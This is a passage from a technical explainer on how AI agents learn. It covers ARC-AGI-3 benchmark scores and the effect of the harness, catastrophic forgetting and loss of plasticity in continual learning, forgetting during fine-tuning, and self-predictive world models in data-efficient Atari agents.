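| July | Claude Opus 5 | Not specified | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's memory features | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not specified | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not specified | 97.7% |
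| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not specified | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | Not specified | 100.0% |

The list gives 99.95% for GPT-6, not 62.7%, so the scores near 100% from October and November probably also come from set-ups with the provider's memory features. They shouldn't be read as a rise from 62.7%.

### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

A model plays ARC-AGI-3 through a program called a harness, which sends it each screen, passes its action to the game and controls how much of the past it can see. OpenAI examined the standard harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly, and found two restrictions. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again from its short notes and a record of its moves. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has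 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the limit allows about 42 screens.

OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with "compaction", in which the model summarises them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Astra's September results on the semi-private games were also higher with OpenAI's features. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's features. Its 99.9% score came from a slightly lower setting, which scored 54.8% with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even with reasoning effort set to "none".

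The size of the effect makes sense if the model learns through its context. Its weights don't change during a game, so everything it has learned about the game is in the text and internal state that carry over from one move to the next. Deleting most of that after each action is a little like erasing AdA's memory in the middle of a trial.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defended its standard harness by arguing that a fair comparison needs one set-up for every company's model, and that a truly general system should be able to cope by writing good notes. Using one set-up is a reasonable way to compare companies, but the second harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers kept their own memories. It also relies on general features that OpenAI uses in its products, unlike harnesses that researchers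 tailor to particular games. One tailored harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another.

With OpenAI's features and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even on games both could finish. That expectation was wrong for frontier models, which tend either to fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

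The score counts only moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the time a model spends reasoning doesn't lower its score. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, whereas Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a similar number of moves doesn't show that a person and a model formed the same ideas or revised them in the same way.

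Astra's notes, which list objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand, give some indication of how it learned. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for combat and moving guards, and then wrote one to check its predictions against what happened. This looks a lot like what EMPA does, except that nobody gave Astra a language for describing games.

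### How unfamiliar the new task can be

A common view is that few-shot ability comes from broad prior training and works only on tasks close to that training. The first half of this view fits the evidence well. EMPA's knowledge came from its designers, that of MAML and AdA from related tasks, and that of language models mainly from text. Double DQN started with no prior knowledge and learned slowly. People also rely on prior knowledge, although the ARC-AGI-3 paper claims that domain knowledge limits the reasoning of AI systems but not that of people. The games in that benchmark rely on knowledge of objects and physics that people acquire very early in life, which is presumably one reason people find them easy.

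It is harder to judge whether the ability extends beyond tasks similar to those in training. The paper argued in March that reasoning models could automate a field only if they already knew enough about it and could get exact feedback on whether their answers were correct. The 0.50% score seemed to support this. But by September a model had mastered games whose designers had tried to make them unlike anything else, which suggests that the tasks don't have to be very similar.

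However, it isn't clear how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. The foundation believes that developers had, deliberately or not, trained models on large numbers of puzzles resembling ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, its two earlier benchmarks of static grids. Its evidence includes a Gemini model that used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. A developer could likewise generate games resembling the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and train on them. The private games are designed to differ from the public ones, which limits how much this would help, but a score alone doesn't show whether a model learns any new game quickly or has practised on thousands of similar games.

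Among smaller models, ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0%, 61.3% and 2.82% on the same tests. A model that can infer a rule from a few fixed examples evidently can't always work out the rules of a game by playing it, even when the same foundation designed both kinds of test with similar coloured grids. A restrictive harness may account for some of the difference.

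Commercial games give less controlled evidence. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. However, that data may well include a great deal about the game's predecessor. Much office work is similar, since an unfamiliar accounting program still resembles older ones whose manuals are in the training data. Learning from a few examples therefore seems more likely to carry over to digital work than to controlling a robot's hands, where text is much less useful.

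### A few attempts on a robot

ARC Prize itself states that ARC-AGI-3 lacks the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, because its games have deterministic rules and fixed goals. Deterministic rules make it much easier to learn from a few examples, since a player can learn from a single push whether a block will move.

A robot's results vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose it is testing a new grip that holds a cup either 80% or 50% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If the true figure is 80%, the odds typically take about 16 attempts to reach 20 to 1. The ARC-AGI-3 games also let a model undo a move, but a robot can't undo dropping a cup.

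People can spare a robot some of this searching by steering its arm through the task, which roboticists call a demonstration. A demonstration shows the robot the goal, which ARC-AGI-3 hides. But the number of demonstrations means little without a description of the test. Ten demonstrations with one mug might be enough for the robot to handle the same mug a few centimetres to the left, but not a mug of another shape or a mug in another kitchen. The number of test attempts also matters. If a robot succeeds in eight of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 44% to 97%.

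The prior training is also harder to supply. MAML and memory-based adaptation both need many tasks to practise on, which XLand's software could generate. If a robot practised 10,000 tasks with ten one-minute attempts at each, one pass would take 69 days without a break. Engineers can generate the tasks in simulation instead, but the robot learns to adapt quickly only to the kinds of change the simulator includes.

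The Physical Atari agent had no such preparation. It trained on only one body, so it was never rewarded for adapting quickly to another. This may partly explain why it took hours to recover after it was moved to a second robot. Practice on many slightly different bodies, with a memory of recent results, might shorten the recovery considerably.

An agent that learns a task quickly may also fail to keep the skill. MAML returns to the same starting weights for each new task, discarding its adaptation to the previous one. An agent that adapts through memory loses what it has learned when that memory is cleared, unless someone saves the memory or trains the skill into the weights. Training the skill into the weights may overwrite an older one.

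## Learning tasks in sequence without losing old skills

Catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity call for different tests. Suppose an experimenter trains a network on Breakout and then on a series of other games. To detect forgetting, the experimenter tests the network on Breakout again without further training. To detect loss of plasticity, the experimenter trains the old network and a new one on the same unfamiliar game and compares the results.

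### How ordinary training causes both failures

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the current error:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\nabla L_B(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\alpha$ is the step size and $L_B$ is the error on the new task, B. The formula leaves out the error on the old task, A, so nothing protects the weights that A needs. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) noted in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that forgetting doesn't occur when training mixes data from all the tasks, because the weights then have to suit all of them at once.

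Loss of plasticity develops more slowly. In many networks, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Training can make the sum negative for every input, so the unit always outputs zero. The gradient for its incoming weights is then zero too, and gradient descent can't reactivate it. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that many units went dormant during long training, while others became near-copies of each other. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues describe a related warning sign. Before a network fails on a new task, its error surface loses most of its useful curvature, and gradient descent makes little progress.

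### Replaying, protecting and separating

The simplest protection against forgetting is to store old data and mix it into later training. DQN does this within a single game. Its million stored frames take up about 7 gigabytes at one byte per pixel, so storing as many for each of its 49 games would take about 350 gigabytes. Kirkpatrick's group considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored data grows with each one. That objection now looks weak for Atari, since 350 gigabytes fits on an ordinary disk. But a robot recording from several cameras for years would fill many disks, and the repeated training would also cost money. Another approach trains a second network to generate imitations of the old data, but *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) points out that this network can forget too.

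Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, is the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed. It stores no old data for this purpose, and instead makes the weights that mattered to the old task harder to change. Training on task B minimises

$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\left(\theta_i-\theta^*_i\right)^2$$

where $\theta^*_i$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on task A, $F_i$ measures how much that weight mattered to task A, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect the old task overall. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important weight.

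The formula comes from Bayes' rule. What task A taught the network about plausible weights becomes the starting belief for task B:

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)-\log p(D_B)$$

The middle term is too complicated to compute for a real network, so EWC replaces it with a bell curve centred on $\theta^*$ and treats the weights as independent. $F_i$, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, sets how narrow the curve is for weight $i$. Near a minimum of task A's error, $F_i$ equals the error's curvature, which is how sharply the error rises as the weight moves.

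Take a network with two weights, both equal to 1 after training on task A. The first matters a great deal to task A ($F_1=10$) and the second hardly at all ($F_2=0.1$), so that

$$L_A=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[10(\theta_1-1)^2+0.1(\theta_2-1)^2\right]$$

Task B needs the weights to add up to 6, and its error is $L_B=\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1+\theta_2-6)^2$. It doesn't matter to task B which weight moves. With $\lambda=1$, training on task B ends as follows:

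| Protection | Final weights | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on B | 1, 1 | 0 | 8 |
| None | 3, 3 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Equally stiff springs (10 and 10) | 1.33, 1.33 | 0.56 | 5.56 |
| EWC (10 and 0.1) | 1.04, 4.60 | 0.66 | 0.06 |

Suppose a network has two weights and task A depends on only one of them. Ordinary training on task B moves both weights equally and ruins performance on task A. Penalizing changes to both weights equally preserves task A but prevents the network from learning task B. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) moves almost only the weight that task A doesn't need. This works because the network has a spare weight, and large networks usually have many. After enough tasks, though, nearly every weight may matter to at least one of them.

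The third approach gives each task its own part of the network. Progressive Networks (2016) adds a new "column" of layers for every task, freezes the old columns, and lets the new column use their outputs. The network can't forget old tasks, because their weights never change. But every new column connects to all the earlier ones, so the network's size grows with the square of the number of tasks. The agent also has to know which task it faces to use the right column.

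### Ten Atari games, then six

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on sets of ten Atari games, drawn at random from 19 that DQN could learn to human level within 50 million frames. The agent played one game for a long stretch, then another, in random order, and returned to some games several times. At intervals the researchers tested it on all ten games without letting it learn. They capped each human-normalised score at 1, so the highest possible total was 10.

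With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never managed more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned to play several, but its total remained below that of ten separate networks. The researchers traced part of the shortfall to $F$, which evidently underestimated how much some weights mattered. They tested this by adding noise to the weights of a trained agent. Noise confined to directions that $F$ marked as completely irrelevant should not have affected the score, but it did as much harm as noise that merely favoured the less important weights.

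The agent also had help beyond the penalty. Its network had about four times as many weights as DQN's, with a few reserved for each game. It kept a separate store of recent experience for each game, and EWC protected a game only after 20 million frames of play. The agent identified which game it was playing by itself, using a simple statistical model of each game's pixels, and telling it which game it was playing improved the results only modestly. But Atari games look so different from one another that recognising them is much easier than noticing that a familiar pump has started to wear out.

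Schwarz and colleagues then measured how this protection affected new learning. They trained agents on up to five Atari games and recorded their score on the next game as a percentage of the score a fresh network achieved on it. Agents without protection scored 117% after one earlier game and 98% after five, while EWC agents reached only 50% to 55%. EWC had preserved old skills partly by making the network less able to learn new ones.

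Progress & Compress, the alternative that Schwarz and colleagues proposed, uses two networks. An "active column" learns the new game without restrictions and can draw on a "knowledge base" of older skills. The knowledge base then learns to imitate the active column, while a version of EWC protects the skills it already holds. When the active column started afresh for each game, it scored 125% to 129% regardless of how many games had come before. The knowledge base did clearly better than EWC on several of the six games and about the same or slightly worse on the rest.

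In a longer sequence from the same paper, networks learned to recognise the letters of 50 alphabets, one alphabet after another. The table gives their average accuracy over all 50 after learning the last one.

| Method | Accuracy after one pass | Accuracy after five passes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 26.2% | 60.7% | 0.2 million |
| EWC | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
| Progress & Compress | 70.3% | 82.8% | 0.7 million |
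| Progressive Networks | 86.5% | – | 108 million |
| A separate network per alphabet | 88.3% | – | 5.7 million |

The figure for EWC includes the old values and importances that it stores for each task. Using a separate network for each task worked better than every method that shared one network. Progressive Networks needed 19 times as many weights as the separate networks and still did slightly worse. Sharing is worthwhile only if old tasks help with new ones, or if nobody can tell the agent which network to use.

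These sequences were short, and the repeat visits made them easier. In the six-game Atari experiment, the agent trained on each game in five separate periods of 50 million frames. Training totalled 1.5 billion frames, or about 289 days of play at normal speed, but covered only those six games. The researchers also assumed that the learner knew when the task had changed. More recent replications have used similar settings. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), which reuses the original paper's title, confirmed on images of handwritten digits that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

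### Thousands of tasks

A network can learn a few tasks without noticeably losing plasticity, so Dohare and colleagues used much longer sequences. Their first test paired up 1,000 categories of photograph, giving about half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 small images and then classified 200 others. The tasks didn't get harder on average, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning.

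Networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen to around or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only very simple distinctions. The researchers tried many architectures and settings, which affected when the decline began, but accuracy still fell severely in a wide range of cases.

In a second test, a network learned five categories of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, with access to all the earlier images. At first its earlier training helped. After 40 categories it began to fall behind networks trained from scratch on the same images, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

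The third test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that earned reward for walking forwards. Every 2 million steps, the friction between its feet and the floor changed. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. The researchers also kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. The ant improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing in every episode. An agent's data changes as its behaviour changes, and this was apparently enough to cause the collapse even though the task stayed the same.

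In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abbas, Zhao and colleagues had already found the same problem in agents related to DQN, which lost the ability to learn good policies as they cycled through a sequence of Atari games.

Dohare's group proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation. It trains the network as usual but keeps replacing the units that contribute least. For each unit it maintains a running measure of usefulness,

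$$u\leftarrow 0.99\,u+0.01\,|h|\sum_k|w_k|$$

where $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are the weights on its connections to the next layer. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 at that step, while a dormant unit contributes nothing. After each ordinary update, the algorithm does the following:

1. It updates the usefulness of every unit.
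2. It sets aside units that are too new to judge, for example those that have had fewer than 1,000 updates.
3. When a replacement is due, it picks the least useful of the remaining units and gives it new random incoming weights.
4. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does.

In the test with 100 categories, the method replaced only about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. That was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in that test, and the method largely prevented it in the ant. Simpler measures also helped, such as a standard penalty on large weights, which let the network keep improving over at least 5,000 of the photograph tasks. Several popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, worsened the loss of plasticity.

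The evidence that networks lose plasticity under ordinary training is strong, because the effect appears in both image tasks and simulated walking, and across many settings. The evidence for continual backpropagation as a remedy is narrower. The photograph test never went back to old pairs, and the test with 100 categories kept training on the old images, so neither shows whether the method prevents forgetting. It resets rarely used units, which might hold an old skill that the agent will need again.

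How far the problem extends to very large networks is also uncertain. In a test with digits, networks with 100 units per layer lost the most plasticity, and those with 10,000 still lost some across 150 tasks. In 2024 a systematic study of large language models would have been too expensive, since a single training run can cost millions of dollars.

The tasks still changed abruptly. Friction jumped from one value to another, and in the photograph test the researchers reset the network's output layer at each change, which they acknowledged gives the learner privileged information. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, criticise continual-learning benchmarks in general for such unnatural shifts. A real robot's gears wear gradually, with no signal to mark the start of a new task.

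### A world too big to finish learning

All of this assumes that an agent needs to keep learning. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave a reason to think so in 2024, which they call the big world hypothesis. According to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's summary of a talk by Javed (Amii, 2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Even with unlimited data, the agent could not represent the best policy. It should therefore use its limited capacity for the part of the world it is in now and change as its surroundings change, which researchers call tracking.

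An agent with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose it has to predict the output of a machine that produces 1 for 1,000 steps, then 0 for 1,000 steps, and so on. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. A tracking agent instead moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each new observation. Just after a switch it is badly wrong, but its squared error then shrinks by 19% per step, and the average over the 1,000 steps is

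$$\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.81^t\approx 0.005$$

This is almost 50 times lower, with the same single weight. An agent large enough to count to 1,000 could predict the switches exactly and stop learning. So the case for endless learning depends on the agent's size relative to the regularities it has to capture.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, try to remove that dependence. They treat the agent as a program running inside its environment, so the environment is larger than the agent no matter how large the agent becomes. They then define a goal called interactivity, which an agent achieves by behaving in increasingly complex ways that it can still predict from its past experience. In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

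That is a coherent formal account of a big world, but it doesn't establish that a kitchen is a big world. The result depends heavily on rewarding the agent for learning new predictions, and there is no obvious reason to give a household robot that goal. The experiments are more informative about current methods. Ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as their size increased.

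The usual reply is that a large pretrained model with a memory and periodic retraining may do well enough. Dohare and colleagues say the most common way to incorporate substantial new data is to retrain from scratch on the old and new data combined. Including the old data prevents forgetting, and starting with fresh weights restores plasticity. Between retrainings, the model can use its memory to keep track of recent events. In the machine example, an agent with fixed weights could do as well as the tracking agent by keeping a running average in its memory.

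Retraining is a persuasive answer when many users need the same thing. If it costs $10 million and the model serves 100 million people, that is ten cents per person. It is much less persuasive for things specific to one robot or household, because no company will retrain a large model to handle one sticky drawer. Retraining also leaves the model out of date between updates. If a company retrains every six months, its model is on average three months behind, plus however long the training takes. Whether memory can fill that gap depends on what the agent has to learn.

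### Teaching a large model something new

Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on a new task, takes less computation than full retraining, but it brings back the problem of forgetting. For example, SIMA 2, a game-playing agent that Google DeepMind built on a language model, lost some of that model's skill in mathematics and science. Since 2025, much of the research has compared two kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from a person or another model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and learns from their scores.

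In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. They trained dozens of versions with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They measured forgetting with six unrelated tests, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on these tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp drop on the unrelated tests.

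Their explanation is that a new task usually has many correct solutions, and some are closer than others to what the model already does. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$ on the new task:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

where $y$ runs over the possible answers. In a small test of this idea, a network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit that was also even, or also odd. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original network answers "4" with probability 0.80, "0" with 0.10 and "7" with 0.10. Training could raise "4" to 0.88 and lower "7" to 0.02, which gives a divergence of about 0.08. It could also raise "0" to 0.88, leaving "4" at 0.10 and "7" at 0.02. That network is right just as often, but its divergence is about 1.6.

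Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it strengthens answers that the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match its examples, even if they differ greatly from those answers. In the digit test, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much networks forgot about a second task, recognising clothes. In the language models, it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

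If this is right, the choice of algorithm matters less than the choice of answers used for training. Two further results support this. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which labels for the digit test would minimize the divergence, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on answers from a network that had already gone through reinforcement learning also matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting.

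This is also the reasoning behind self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. In one version, the model answers questions with a worked example in its input, then trains on those answers with the example removed. The answers demonstrate the new skill but stay close to how the model already writes. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested a simpler method, in which models trained on answers they had written before any fine-tuning. It also tested reinforcement learning and imitation of a much larger model, and it also found that supervised fine-tuning forgets more than reinforcement learning across several tasks and models.

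Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, examined the internal parts of the same 3-billion-weight model and argued that divergence in its outputs doesn't fully predict what it forgets. Reinforcement learning left more of the original circuits intact but learned the new task more slowly. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that even correct examples can cause forgetting, because the network also learns their style, which shifts its decisions about content.

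A more basic limitation of reinforcement learning is that it can only strengthen correct answers the model already produces. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds supervised examples of difficult problems and freezes the weights that matter most to skills the model gained from reinforcement learning. This freezing is a cruder version of EWC. *InfoSFT* (2026) keeps supervised training but weights some words in each example more than others, and reports a better balance between learning and forgetting in mathematics, programming and reasoning.

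*RL's Razor* tested one new task at a time, much as the earliest studies of forgetting did. A model that forgets very little after one task could still forget a lot after 50, and preserving old skills doesn't guarantee that it can still learn new ones. Results from a 3-billion-weight model are also weak evidence about the largest commercial systems, which might have more spare capacity.

*Nested Learning* (2025) changes the design of the model instead. Its Hope model has several levels of memory that update at different speeds, so fast levels can absorb recent input while slow ones preserve older knowledge. The idea resembles the two networks in Progress & Compress, but Hope uses more than two speeds. Some of the paper's tests require a model to find or use information in long documents, including medical records. These are useful tests of memory, but reading a long document is much easier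 than handling months of changing work.

### Changed weights and saved notes

An office assistant that writes "this client wants invoices in euros" in a file and reads the file the next day has improved without any change to its weights. For many purposes this is better than training, because a person can read the note, correct it or copy it to another assistant, and the note can't damage the model's arithmetic. But the model has to reread the note every time, and it can use it only in ways that its existing weights allow. Some skills are also much harder to put into words than facts are, such as how hard to pull a drawer that sticks.

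Researchers can tell the two kinds of improvement apart by erasing the memory and repeating the test. Any skill that survives is in the weights. The distinction matters for claims about continual learning because a system with fixed weights can't suffer catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense. Its old skills remain intact by design, although a misleading note could still make it perform badly.

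*VLRLA* (2026) applies the memory-based adaptation that AdA used in XLand to robot arms, again with fixed weights. It uses a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model's input also includes the robot's past attempts, their rewards and a marker for the end of each attempt. This raised success rates in simulation, including on difficult tasks absent from training, and made physical robots better at handling objects. In simulation, the robot got the full benefit only if it kept updating its history.

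Some systems change only part of what they have learned. The survey *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes robots that update their estimates of which actions will succeed, while the network that proposes the actions stays frozen. Such a robot can get better at choosing among movements it already knows, but it can't learn a movement that the frozen network never proposes.

Other robots change their policies, as the Physical Atari agent did after its body changed. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes a robot fleet that practises by itself and improves a pretrained policy using rewards that the model predicts, so no person has to score each attempt. It also describes a navigation model that keeps learning by reinforcement learning in open environments.

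Much less of this evidence concerns old skills. *RL's Razor* included one robot experiment, which trained a model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can and then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning again preserved the old skill better than supervised fine-tuning. However, the robot was simulated and had only one new task to learn.

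## Self-supervised prediction in games

Robots collect experience slowly, so it matters how much an agent learns from each hour of it. In a game, an agent that predicts what it will observe next can learn from every screen, including those where the score doesn't change.

### What the network predicts

The most literal approach is to predict the next screen pixel by pixel. SimPLe, an Atari agent from 2019, did this and then practised on the predicted screens, but it took weeks to train. Pixel prediction also tends to neglect small objects. The ball in Breakout covers only a few of the 7,056 pixels in a shrunken frame, so a network can predict almost the whole picture correctly and still leave out the ball. Another approach hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.

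Many data-efficient agents predict a code instead, meaning the list of numbers with which the network summarises a screen. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, called their version SPR. An encoder $f$ turns the current screen $o_t$ into a code, and a transition network $h$ predicts the following codes from the actions that the agent took:

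$$\hat z_t=f(o_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+k+1}=h(\hat z_{t+k},a_{t+k})$$

A second "target" encoder computes codes for the screens that really followed. After some extra layers, which turn the predicted codes into $\hat y$ and the real ones into $\tilde y$, the loss compares their directions:

$$L_{\text{SPR}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{\tilde y_{t+k}\cdot\hat y_{t+k}}{\lVert\tilde y_{t+k}\rVert\,\lVert\hat y_{t+k}\rVert}$$

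Each term is 1 if the two codes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Training minimises this loss together with the usual reinforcement learning loss, so both losses train the encoder.

If the encoder gives every screen the same code, each prediction is perfect and the loss reaches its minimum of −5, even though the code contains no information about the game. Researchers call this collapse. An ordinary squared error makes collapse even easier, because halving every code cuts the error to a quarter. When Schwarzer's group tried a squared error, the agent played barely better than random.

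SPR's main protection against giving all screens the same code is that gradients don't flow through the target encoder, so training moves the prediction towards the real code without directly moving the real code. The target encoder's weights are a copy or a slow average of the main encoder's. Letting gradients through lowered the median human-normalised score from 0.415 to 0.278. The researchers suspect that the reinforcement learning loss also helps, since an agent that gives all screens the same code must also give them the same value. Another remedy is to redraw the screen from its code, because a single code can't produce two different pictures.

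Looking further ahead helped too. Predicting one step ahead instead of five lowered the median to 0.301.

### How much of the gain comes from prediction

The usual test is Atari 100k, which allows 111 minutes of play on each of 26 games. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) compared agents on it using the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs, which a few enormous scores can't distort. The paper's own agent, BBF, is listed last in the table. DER, which has no self-supervised loss, is a version of Rainbow (a descendant of DQN) tuned to learn from little data.

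| Agent | Interquartile mean | Median | Mean | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER (2019) | 0.183 | 0.189 | 0.350 | 2 |
| SPR (2020) | 0.337 | 0.396 | 0.616 | 6 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 1.020 | 1.116 | 1.945 | 14 |
| SR-SPR (2023) | 0.631 | 0.685 | 1.272 | 9 |
| BBF (2023) | 1.045 | 0.917 | 2.247 | 12 |

SPR's own controls suggest that self-prediction accounts for slightly less than half of the improvement in the median score. SPR's published median was 0.415, 55% above the previous best of 0.268, but the same agent with the same image augmentation (small random shifts and colour changes) and no self-prediction already reached 0.346. Self-prediction had a larger effect on the mean, raising it from 0.480 to 0.704.

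The effect was much bigger in EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. Before each move, this agent compares its options by searching through predicted codes. It builds on DeepMind's MuZero, whose model learns only from rewards, values and moves. EfficientZero adds a self-supervised loss much like SPR's and two changes to how it estimates future reward. Without that loss, its median score fell from 1.090 to 0.340, a larger drop than from removing either of the other changes.

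Ye and colleagues also trained a separate network to redraw screens from the agent's codes. It could redraw the current screen with or without the self-supervised loss, but it could redraw predicted screens only with the loss. This is good evidence that the loss improved the model the agent plans with. However, the three separate drops in the median add up to about 1.54, more than the agent's whole score, so the changes must depend on one another, and self-supervision can't be given a fixed share of the credit.

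SR-SPR and BBF both outperformed SPR but kept its self-prediction loss, so that loss can't explain the improvement. SR-SPR periodically resets part of the network, which lets it train many more times on the same experience without overfitting to its earliest data. BBF adds a much larger network and stronger resets, and it makes eight updates per decision, where DQN made one every four decisions. Enlarging SR-SPR's network without BBF's other changes lowered its performance. Removing self-prediction from BBF still lowered performance substantially. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks self-prediction sixth in importance among BBF's techniques, with network size, the number of updates and the resets all ranked higher.

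The highest mean and median come from *EfficientZero V2* (2024), which reports 2.428 and 1.286. The scores it lists for individual games give a mean of about 2.68 and a median of about 1.23, so the decimals are not very reliable. It is hard to establish whether this is still the record, because papers report different averages and compare against different methods. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined five BBF networks and raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96, using about eight times as much compute. Both figures come from a setting that needs less compute, with two updates per decision, and both are below BBF's published 1.045.

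For comparison, DQN averaged 2.20 on the same 26 games, with a median of 0.959, after 500 times as much play. EfficientZero V2's gain in data efficiency is very large but uneven. It scored 0 in Freeway, where the tester scored 29.6, and 99.8 in Private Eye, where the tester scored 69,571. The benchmark leaves out games that need advanced exploration or memory, and it tests each agent only on the game it trained on.

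### Practising inside a world model

EfficientZero uses its model to choose the next move, while the Dreamer agents practice inside theirs, which their developers call training in imagination. The series began in 2019, and its second version reached superhuman scores on Atari with plenty of data. Dreamer 3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, an open-ended building game, from 1,400 hours of its own play and no human examples. It received its inventory as data and could craft objects with single commands, which made the task easier.

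Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, learns only from recordings. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, chose this restriction with robots in mind, since letting a half-trained robot practise is often unsafe. Training has three phases:

1. **Learn to predict.** One network compresses each video frame into a code and learns by redrawing frames from which up to 90% of the patches are missing. A second network predicts the next frame's code from earlier codes and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
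2. **Imitate and learn the rewards.** The researchers tell the model which of 20 tasks is under way, such as "mine iron ore". It learns to predict the player's next actions and whether the task has just succeeded.
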